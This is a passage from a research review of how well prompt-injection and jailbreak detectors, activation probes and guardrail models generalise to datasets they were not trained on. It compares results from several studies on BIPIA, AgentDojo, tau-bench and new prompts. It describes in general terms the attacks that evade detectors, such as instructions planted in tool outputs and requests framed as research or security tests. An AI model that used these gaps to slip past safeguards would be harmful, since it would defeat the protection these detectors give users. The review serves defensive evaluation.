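| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Held-out accuracy across the 17 datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The type of attack did not reliably predict accuracy. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but the Llama probe detected 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. Accuracy also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

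### Learning to recognise the dataset

Fomin's explanation starts with the 11 of 17 datasets that have only one label. Six contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless prompts. Anything that reveals which of these datasets a prompt came from also reveals its label. For instance, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that learned to flag this system prompt would get every Mosscap item right in a random split, but that rule would be useless on any other source. A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals the dataset.

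The activations contain enough information to identify the source dataset in most cases. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this from the activations that the main Llama probe reads, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder. This tool converts activations into a much longer list of features (131,072 here), only a few dozen of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

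To look for shortcuts among these features, Fomin measured how well each one kept its coefficient when a dataset left the training data. If w_j is feature j's coefficient in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient with dataset i held out, its retention is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full classifier. The coefficient stays near 2.0 when most of the datasets are held out one at a time, but drops to 0.4 when Mosscap is held out, so the feature's retention is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients for each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 7 at 0.3 and rising to 28 at 0.7.

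Eight of the 14 features were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active more often on malicious prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack, but they lost most of their weight when one particular dataset was held out. One kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was held out.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious, though. A feature that responds to requests for a password would probably lose weight without Mosscap, because few other prompts in the pool ask for one, but it would still be a real sign of an attack.

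Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly whether probes rely on superficial patterns. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts but recognised only 8% to 37% of the edited ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the edited prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

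The probes were evidently responding to phrasing. But each was trained on only one source of harmless prompts, so its training data included few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones. A probe trained on Fomin's larger pool might rely less on phrasing.

### Shortcuts are not the whole explanation

Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, and the mean AUC on held-out datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Removing them should have made a clear difference if they caused the gap. Fomin interprets the result as a sign that other features carry the same information, and explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

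Single-label datasets can't explain the whole drop either. On five datasets that contain both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average with leave-one-dataset-out testing than with cross-validation.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. Four reweighted the training prompts by dataset size, attack category or label, and changed aggregate performance on held-out datasets by −1.0 to 0.0 points. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for using information that reveals the dataset, raised aggregate performance by 0.4 points but gave unstable results on individual datasets. Removing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.

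The seventh remedy was to delete the 16 directions in activation space that best separate the datasets. This lowered performance by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. The effect varied between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the LLMail-Inject emails and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with information that identifies an attack.

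When one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of an attack, holding it out also removes nearly all of that attack's training examples, so accuracy may fall simply because the probe had no chance to learn about the attack. Fomin's results for whole categories partly fit this explanation. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when each was held out alone, with the other still in the training data, and 44.6% when both were held out. But accuracy on the LLMail-Inject emails rose by 9.9 points when the two other datasets of planted instructions were also held out.

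Topics missing from the training data also seem to lower scores in abusive language detection. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared random splits with chronological ones and attributed most of the performance loss to changes in topic.

Scores may also fall because datasets disagree about labels. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, combined 16 public benchmarks and checked for prompts that appear in more than one with conflicting labels. They describe this as the most common hidden data-quality problem in such collections. The exact copies that Fomin found across datasets were all harmless prompts, so none had conflicting labels. Similar prompts could still have different labels in different datasets, and a probe that had learned one dataset's definition of an attack would then be marked wrong for applying it to another.

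### What the gap measures

In Fomin's study, cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing use the same test prompts and differ only in the training data. The fall in AUC therefore measures how much a probe gains from training on other prompts from the same source. It is different from the error in the covariance formula, which concerns one fixed classifier on different cases. Like He and colleagues' network experiment, this comparison can't show whether uncollected cases are harder than collected ones.

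Some of that gain is ordinary learning, because holding out a dataset also removes its examples from training. BIPIA, a dataset of instructions planted in emails, code and tables, supplies about 29% of the malicious prompts in the pool. A developer who trains on all 17 datasets will probably have a better detector than most of those Fomin tested.

The AUCs in the first table also pool scores from different probes. Suppose datasets A and B each contain 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The probe trained without A gives A's attacks 0.9 and its harmless prompts 0.6. The probe trained without B gives B's attacks 0.5 and its harmless prompts 0.1. Each probe ranks its test set perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But in the pooled data, B's attacks score below A's harmless prompts, so the AUC is only 0.75.

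Cross-validation mixes scores from five probes, but their training data is so similar that the scores should be on nearly the same scale. Mismatched scales may therefore explain part of the measured gap. They can't explain poor ranking within a single held-out dataset, where all the scores come from one probe. Fomin reports within-dataset AUCs for the six datasets that contain both labels, ranging from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard.

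The accuracy figures depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. If all the scores shift up or down on an unfamiliar dataset, accuracy can drop sharply even if the classifier still ranks examples well. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one point on jayavibhav, so a poor threshold probably explains little of the 25-point fall there.

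A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), held out datasets in the same way but compared each one's attacks with a shared pool of harmless prompts from other sources. The Llama probe's AUC for the jayavibhav attacks was 0.954, so they were fairly easy to tell from ordinary harmless prompts. The low accuracy on jayavibhav in the earlier study may therefore have more to do with that dataset's own harmless prompts or its labels. The comparison is loose because the later study used fewer datasets and at most 2,000 prompts from each. David and Fomin also warn that scores from different held-out folds are not on quite the same scale.

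Across the nine datasets with attacks in the later study, the Llama probe averaged an AUC of about 0.90, but it caught only 31% of attacks on average at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 78% on AdvBench and 5% on Mosscap.

David and Fomin improved both figures by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign. The average AUC rose to 0.94 and the average detection rate to about 51%. They did not run a matching random split, so it is unclear whether the instruction narrows the gap between random-split and held-out scores or raises both.

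Some smaller problems affect the comparisons in Fomin's original study:

- The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples. The Mosscap figures use 27,728 prompts from the official test split and 10,114 from Fomin's pool. The official deepset split has only 116 prompts, which gives the 2.5-point fall a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be chance.
- Fomin generally chose which layer of each language model to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets. This flatters the leave-one-dataset-out results. On Llama, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers tried, although the main Llama results use the final layer and not the best one.
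- The 95% confidence interval for the Llama probe's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the prompts as independent. It does not allow for the choice of datasets. Held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of about 16 points across the 17 datasets, so their average of 80.6% has a standard error of about four points, even if one regards them as a random sample of possible datasets.

### A stand-in for an unknown collection process

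Researchers and companies chose to publish the 17 datasets, and Fomin chose to include them, so they are not a random sample of the sources a detector will be used on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a detector trained on some public datasets performs on another. It may perform better or worse on prompts that nobody collected.

Deployment may be harder than a held-out dataset because public datasets have a lot in common. Their builders often copy each other's methods, and Fomin notes that the test understates the gap in deployment when the datasets share a methodology. About 10.5% of the prompts are exact copies of harmless prompts in another dataset, so a probe may have seen some of the "held-out" harmless prompts during training. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap. Goehausen and Sousa point out that the language models may also have seen the public datasets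 during their own training, and holding a dataset out of a probe's training doesn't undo that.

On the other hand, the datasets differ in ways that real traffic may not. Fomin's pool includes Mosscap's fixed system prompt, emails from an energy company and simulated tool calls, each in its own format. A detector used for one email assistant may receive new prompts that are much more similar to its training data than these datasets are to each other.

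The size of the fall also depends on how many sources remain in training. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B can be set beside Fomin's:

| Training data | AdvBench attacks caught | HarmBench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: ForbiddenQuestions and harmless instructions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
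| Wang and colleagues: BeaverTailsEval and harmless instructions | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin: all the other datasets in the pool | 90.8% | 42.8% |

On random splits, all three probes had an accuracy of at least 99% or an AUC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues used a different kind of classifier, a support vector machine, but the variety of the training data is a more likely reason for such large differences. In the first row, for example, the harmful training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were instructions. AdvBench consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would label most of them harmless.

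Narrow training can also cause false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained detectors on one of four datasets at a time and tested them on the other three. A conventional classifier trained on the TomGibbs dataset flagged an average of 47% of the harmless prompts in the other datasets and missed 17% of the attacks. The paper's own method reduced false alarms to 33% but missed 26% of the attacks.

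Scores do not always fall when attacks are held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions, holding out one of four families of attacks at a time. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms. The families share the same goal, which may make them unusually alike. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from a random split of the same data, so a detector that had only learned to recognise harmless prompts from that data would have done well too.

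### A vendor's test of its own detector

Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate, a commercial detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Their main results come from five-fold cross-validation with prompts randomly assigned to folds. The detector's F1 was 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 98.7% at the threshold that maximized F1, where the false-positive rate was 4.2%. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%.

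Goehausen and Sousa also ran a version with grouped folds. Their software breaks each prompt into overlapping five-character sequences and links two prompts if they share at least about 80% of the distinct sequences in the two combined. Each linked group goes into a single fold, so the detector never trains on a near-duplicate of a test prompt. The difference in F1 between random and grouped folds estimates how much near-duplicates inflate the score. They define this difference but do not report it. They acknowledge that the method misses heavy paraphrases and translations, and that if there are no near-duplicates, the grouped folds are just another random split.

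For leave-one-dataset-out testing, they chart each benchmark's F1 relative to the average over held-out benchmarks. The chart shows which benchmarks are hardest, but not how far scores fell from the cross-validated results. They single out only ilion-bench, which scored far below the average and which they describe as unusual because of its role-playing structure. But ilion-bench also had the lowest F1 in ordinary cross-validation, at 74.6%, so its low held-out score may be partly due to prompts that are hard even for a detector trained on similar ones.

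Goehausen and Sousa also checked the detector's existing predictions against shuffled labels. The predictions did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that the detector was not exploiting leaks between folds. But a detector that had memorised every test prompt would also do no better than chance against shuffled labels. A useful check would retrain the detector on the shuffled labels. They say their software can do this, but this check did not include it.

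### Simulating collection on one pool of prompts

No published study appears to have done for prompts what Zhao and colleagues did for links, although some come close. Such a study would apply several simulated collection processes to one large pool of prompts and test each resulting classifier on the prompts its process missed.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) varied how the training data was produced and kept the test set the same. For each of six test sets, Claude Opus 5 wrote five sets of instructions for generating examples. One set imitated the test set closely, and the others changed features such as subject area or conversation length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then generated 600 examples from each, and the researchers trained a probe on them.

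The gap in AUC between the best and worst instructions was 0.01 on one test set and 0.23 on another. Redrawing the examples from the same instructions changed the AUC little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016. How training data is produced can therefore affect AUC a great deal, but this experiment did not test the probes on cases that each process would leave out.

Razo and Kübler compared a random sample of online comments from Civil Comments with a sample that covered many topics and one made up only of comments that mentioned "Trump". F1 for abusive comments was higher on the "Trump" sample (38.9) than on the random one, but lower on the sample that covered many topics. A biased sample can therefore give a higher or lower score than a random one from the same pool, although the "Trump" sample also had a larger share of abusive comments, which tends to raise F1. Razo and Kübler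 left training on one kind of sample and testing on another to future work.

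## Do released detectors keep their benchmark scores on inputs collected another way?

Many do not. Unlike the classifiers in leave-one-dataset-out tests, a released detector is already trained, and only its inputs change. Two studies tested released models on inputs collected in different ways. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that the best of fifteen prompt-injection detectors on one benchmark caught almost none of the injections in another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe. The model that was most accurate on published prompts labeled only a third of Young's new prompts correctly.

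### Tool outputs with certain labels

AI agents call tools, for example to search a mailbox or list bank transactions. A calendar entry or product listing that a tool returns may contain a prompt injection, so some developers screen every tool output with a detector. The usual benchmarks consist of prompts and documents, so Liu wanted to test detectors on tool outputs.

AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks planted in the data. The 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, all certain to be harmless. Liu then planted an attack at every point where AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

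Liu first tried a simpler method, searching the outputs for the text of the attack. The search labelled every output that contained one of the attacks as harmless, because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output.

τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and has no built-in place for attacks. Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, since marketplace sellers write these, and replayed the calls in the same way. This gave 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 injected ones. The third benchmark was BIPIA, for which Liu inserted attack strings into emails, tables and answers to coding questions (1,200 harmless items and 2,435 injected).

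Liu also used two general-purpose language models as judges. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked it whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

### A different winner on each benchmark

The table gives the detection rates of six of the fifteen detectors and one of the judges at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu set each threshold on the harmless items in the same test set.

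| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard scores 93 percentage points higher on BIPIA than on AgentDojo, and 42 points higher than on τ-bench. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, scores 44 points lower on BIPIA than on AgentDojo, and 62 points lower than on τ-bench. A developer who relied on BIPIA would therefore overestimate PIGuard and underestimate Horizon-Labs, at least for agents like those in AgentDojo and τ-bench.

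The ranking of the detectors also changed, as the ranking of link-prediction methods did when researchers switched crawlers. Kendall's tau between the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings was 0.01. Of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 detectors, 53 were in the same order on both benchmarks, about as many as expected by chance. Leaving out PIGuard raises tau only to about 0.12, so that detector alone doesn't explain the change.

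The rankings from the two agent benchmarks agreed on 67 of the 105 pairs of detectors (tau = 0.28). This is compatible with no relationship (p = 0.17), but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate one. The rankings by false alarms on harmless tool outputs agreed much better (tau = 0.67).

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated. At the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on BIPIA to 0.83 on AgentDojo, which is a substantial drop but much smaller than the drop in its detection rate.

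The AgentDojo detection rates are also less precise than the 585 harmless outputs in Liu's main test set suggest, because these are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. One or two distinct outputs therefore determine the 1% threshold. Liu reports that a few high-scoring harmless outputs made the Llama judge's threshold unstable, and the 95% confidence interval for its 55.3% detection rate runs from 27% to 75%. The fall in PIGuard's AUC is firmer evidence because AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

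### What the detectors had seen in training

Before Liu's study, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested several detectors on BIPIA, which it treated as different from their training data. It found PIGuard effective against the email and table attacks.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced PIGuard under an earlier name. Li and Liu trained the detector on data from 20 public datasets and reported that it caught 77.4% of attacks in a test that drew partly on BIPIA. But they had published the training data, and Liu (not the co-author of *InjecGuard*) found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. These were full emails, tables and coding answers, some with attacks and some without.

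Liu's audit largely rules out the possibility that PIGuard did well on BIPIA by memorising the attack strings. BIPIA divides its strings into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. PIGuard scored 95.1% on the test-half attacks alone, which is the figure in the table, and 97.9% on both halves together, so memorised strings added less than three points.

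PIGuard was trained on one half of BIPIA and tested on the other, which is not unusual. Both halves came from the same source and have attacks in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's BIPIA score is close to what a random split would measure.

Training on some of BIPIA's documents might also have raised PIGuard's score. Its training data included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean coding answers, and Liu does not report separate results for documents absent from training. However, the training data included only 0.3% of the tables, and Mozilla.ai found PIGuard effective on those too, so recognising individual documents is probably not the main reason for its high score.

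InjecAgent provided a more direct test of memorisation. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only in short prompts that paired each attack with a generic task. In τ-bench, all 62 appeared inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording apparently did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

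This comparison is fairly weak by itself because it includes only nine unseen attacks, in roughly 90 outputs. If those nine were slightly easier to detect than the rest, the comparison could miss a real benefit from having seen the others.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. The results for Horizon-Labs support this, since its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of the detector's training sources and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks.

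Other detectors fit this pattern less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prismor, trained on ordinary prompts, caught 72.2%. Liu suggests that Prismor did well because AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, much like the direct attacks in prompt datasets. That seems plausible, but it means that an attack's wording matters as well as the text around it. Liu could also audit the training data of only two detectors, and the audit searched for exact copies, which misses paraphrases.

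Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, isolated one aspect of form by changing only the names of the tools. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. The detectors included a neural network that reads the sequence of tools the agent called and a logistic regression that reads only general behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the outputs.

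With every tool name visible, the neural network had an AUC of 0.936 and the regression had 0.830. When the researchers masked all the tool names at test time, the network's AUC fell to 0.674, while the regression's stayed the same because the regression never used the names. The attacks and their labels were the same in both tests. The network's AUC fell because it had never learned to handle the code for an unknown tool. A version trained with a random fifth of the names hidden had an AUC of 0.794 with every name masked, and did no worse than the original when all the names were visible.

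### New prompts for guardrail models

Young collected about 1,300 prompts from published datasets, including harmful requests from JailbreakBench, ordinary conversations with an assistant and two collections of jailbreaks. Young then added 145 new prompts. Many of these presented a request as part of legitimate work, such as academic research or a company's security test, and others used emotional pressure or tried to override the model's instructions. Annotators labelled which prompts a guardrail should block, and their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

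Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Young calls this drop the generalisation gap and gives exact figures for nine of the ten models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest gap, falling from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless by Young's totals, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. (Young's counts for each source add up to 1,545, 100 more than the stated total, and the excess is in the harmless prompts.) A model that blocked everything would score 62% on the published prompts and 93% on the new ones, while a model that let everything through would score 38% and 7%.

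The estimates below of how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set are based on Young's overall figures. They assume that each model handled the ten new harmless prompts about as well as harmless prompts in general. If that assumption is wrong, the last column could be off by several points.

| Model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
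|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | about 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard lost accuracy because they caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts, and the changed mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost none of their drop. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, nearly all of it because of the changed mix. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets, and the new set had few harmless prompts for it to classify correctly.

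Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did poorly on both sets, although Young describes the small gap between its scores as the best generalisation. It caught about half the harmful prompts in each set and was wrong on about a third of the harmless ones. Many of its errors may have had little to do with the prompts' content. Young reports that it answered the request instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases, and that it explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. Most of its other errors on harmful prompts were probably outputs that Young's software could not read as a verdict. A fault like that would lower accuracy on both sets and leave only a small gap.

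### Were the new inputs simply harder?

Young wrote the new prompts to test how guardrails handle requests that sound legitimate, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. The models were wrong on 96.8% of the prompts with a corporate framing. Neither the new prompts nor the published ones are a random sample of what users send, so Qwen3Guard's 33.8% accuracy on the new prompts is not an estimate of its accuracy in use.

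The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3Guard falling from first to fifth of nine. If the new prompts were harder by the same amount for every model, the ranking should have stayed about the same. But the change is weak evidence against that explanation, because models that flag a lot also score better on the new set. The top two on it, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, each wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts overall.

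Liu's results are harder to explain by a difference in benchmark difficulty. Prismor fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%, so neither benchmark is harder for every detector. Abbasi and colleagues also ruled out general difficulty as the reason their own detectors did worse on another benchmark. A text classifier trained on AgentDrift had an AUC of 0.999 there but did no better than chance on AgentDojo (0.520). The same kind of classifier reached 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

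In both cases, the classifier may have relied on particular strings rather than learned to recognise hijacked agents. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" was common in harmless sessions and rare in attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor trained on neither benchmark, reached an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions fits the user's request, without using the tool outputs.

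### Were benchmark items in the training data?

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the published prompts during training, but did not search any model's training data. Developers could have trained on any of the published datasets, so the study cannot rule out training overlap. Young adds that the gap could instead come from a difference in the kind of prompt or from overfitting to a style.

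But public availability alone did not produce high scores. Across the models, the error rate was about 55% on the two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories. If developers did train on all of these datasets, most of the models learned little from the jailbreaks.

Liu can rule out memorised attack strings as the main reason for PIGuard's high BIPIA score, but not the broader advantage of having trained on inputs from the same benchmark. That advantage is hard to separate from biased collection, because a detector trained on a benchmark has learned from data that over-represents that benchmark's kind of input, even if no test item was copied. Liu could not audit the training data of thirteen detectors, so even direct copying remains possible for them.

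Copied benchmark items also can't explain all the differences between benchmarks. The Llama judge's training data ended six months before AgentDojo appeared, yet the judge had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo and only 0.59 on BIPIA, an older benchmark. Nobody had trained the judge as an injection detector, so biased detector training examples can't explain the difference either. The two benchmarks must differ in how hard their attacks are for the judge, or in what they count as an attack.

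### Do the benchmarks define harm in the same way?

All the attacks in Liu's AgentDojo tests are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA includes many attacks with milder goals, such as getting the assistant to do a harmless, unrelated task or change the format of its answer. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks. The next best system caught 39%, and no other system caught more than 20%. The other judge, Qwen2.5-7B, caught most of the attacks hidden in coding answers but only 1% of those that would change how the assistant answered the user's own question.

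A developer might reasonably decide that a detector need not stop unwanted format changes. BIPIA would then include cases from outside the target population, and a low score on it may not matter much to that developer. Liu's labels identify with certainty which outputs contain planted text, but they don't establish which planted text a detector should flag. Liu used only one wording of the judges' question, so it is unclear how much better the judges would do if asked about these milder goals directly.

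Definitions probably matter even more in Young's study. Some of the new prompts were plainly manipulative, but others are hard to call harmful. One was a request for a late refund because of a death in the family, and another was a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young listed the chemicals question as a boundary case, and the error counts imply that at least nine of the ten boundary cases were labeled "block". The high agreement between annotators shows that they applied the same standard, but the guardrails' developers may have used a different one.

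*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) shows how much a benchmark score can depend on which prompts are counted as unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe, and users decide whether controversial prompts count as unsafe. Counting them as unsafe gave the 8B model an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat. Counting them as safe gave the same model, on the same prompts, 76.0 on Aegis and 82.8 on ToxicChat. The better setting depended on how strictly each benchmark's builders had defined harm.

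Young's description of the software that read the models' verdicts mentions "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial", the verdict that borderline requests are most likely to receive. If the software failed to recognise it, some of Qwen3Guard's errors on the new prompts could come from the software rather than the model.

When a benchmark tests for something a detector wasn't built to find, the low score can also look like memorisation. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on their own set of 50 prompts but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, and they took this as evidence of memorisation. But the harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests for harmful content that don't try to override the model's instructions, so a detector built only to find injections should let them through.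 The JailbreakBench score is therefore not evidence of a weakness in ProtectAI v2, although the detector did catch less than 1% of the injections in both BIPIA and AgentDojo at Liu's threshold.

### How much is due to biased collection?

Liu's results are stronger evidence of biased collection than Young's. PIGuard did best on a benchmark that had contributed to its training data, and poorly on AgentDojo, whose inputs were of a kind it had not seen. General difficulty and memorised attack strings can't explain this pattern. A different definition of an attack probably partly explains other detectors' low BIPIA scores, but it doesn't explain why PIGuard gave high scores to harmless messages from AgentDojo's tools.

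Biased collection may also explain some of Qwen3Guard's drop in score on Young's prompts. To create training examples, the Qwen Team listed keywords for each type of harm, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives, and had language models write prompts around them. This would produce many requests that name the harm outright, whereas Young's new prompts usually avoid such words. But prompts that avoid them may be harder for any classifier, however its developers collected the training data. Young's study has no comparison that could separate the two explanations.

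Neither study establishes how large the error is for a particular deployment. BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench are all artificial collections, and Liu chose which attacks to plant in τ-bench and where. Putting the same instructions in customer reviews might have favoured different detectors. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds on what these detectors would achieve against someone trying to evade them.

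## What does an unrepresentative sample of harmless prompts do to the alarm threshold?

A threshold set on an unrepresentative sample of harmless prompts can make a detector raise several times as many false alarms as its operators intended, or sometimes far fewer, and a random split won't reveal either error. Liu set thresholds on the test items themselves, which favoured the detectors, because operators have to choose a threshold in advance from whatever harmless prompts they have.

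### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer has 400 harmless prompts, all tidy instructions from a published dataset, and wants a false-positive rate of 5%. The developer splits them at random into a validation set and a test set of 200 each, and sets the threshold so that ten validation prompts, or 5%, score above it. About 5% of the test prompts will also score above it, because they came from the same source.

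Now suppose only half of the harmless prompts from real users are tidy instructions. The other half are messier or touch on sensitive subjects, and 25% of them score above the threshold. The real false-positive rate is then 15%, but the random split still gives 5%, no matter how many tidy instructions the developer collects.

The covariance formula covers this case. Let F(x) be 1 if the detector flags harmless prompt x and 0 if it doesn't. By choosing the threshold, the developer has fixed the rate on collected prompts at the target α, so apart from chance,

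real false-positive rate = α − Cov(π, F) / E[π]

If the prompts that cause false alarms are less likely to be collected, the covariance is negative and the real rate is above α.

Even with a representative sample, the real false alarm rate also depends on chance. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it varies from one sample of n prompts to another with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate. For 200 prompts and a 5% target, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points.

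A stricter limit on the false-alarm rate requires a larger sample of harmless prompts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum sample size as n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate exceeds it. To be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 harmless prompts, and with exactly 299 the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

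These results assume that the sample resembles later traffic. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for phishing detectors, offers a guarantee on the false-positive rate without assuming how the scores are distributed. But the guarantee requires the harmless calibration examples to be exchangeable with later harmless ones, and tidy instructions are not exchangeable with messy user prompts.

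### From curated instructions to user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far thresholds set on curated prompts miss their target. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 instructions from Dolly, then applied them to 500 harmless user prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. They tested five detectors on four language models:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts.
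- The linear probe is a logistic regression on activations.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- Windowed perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds the text.

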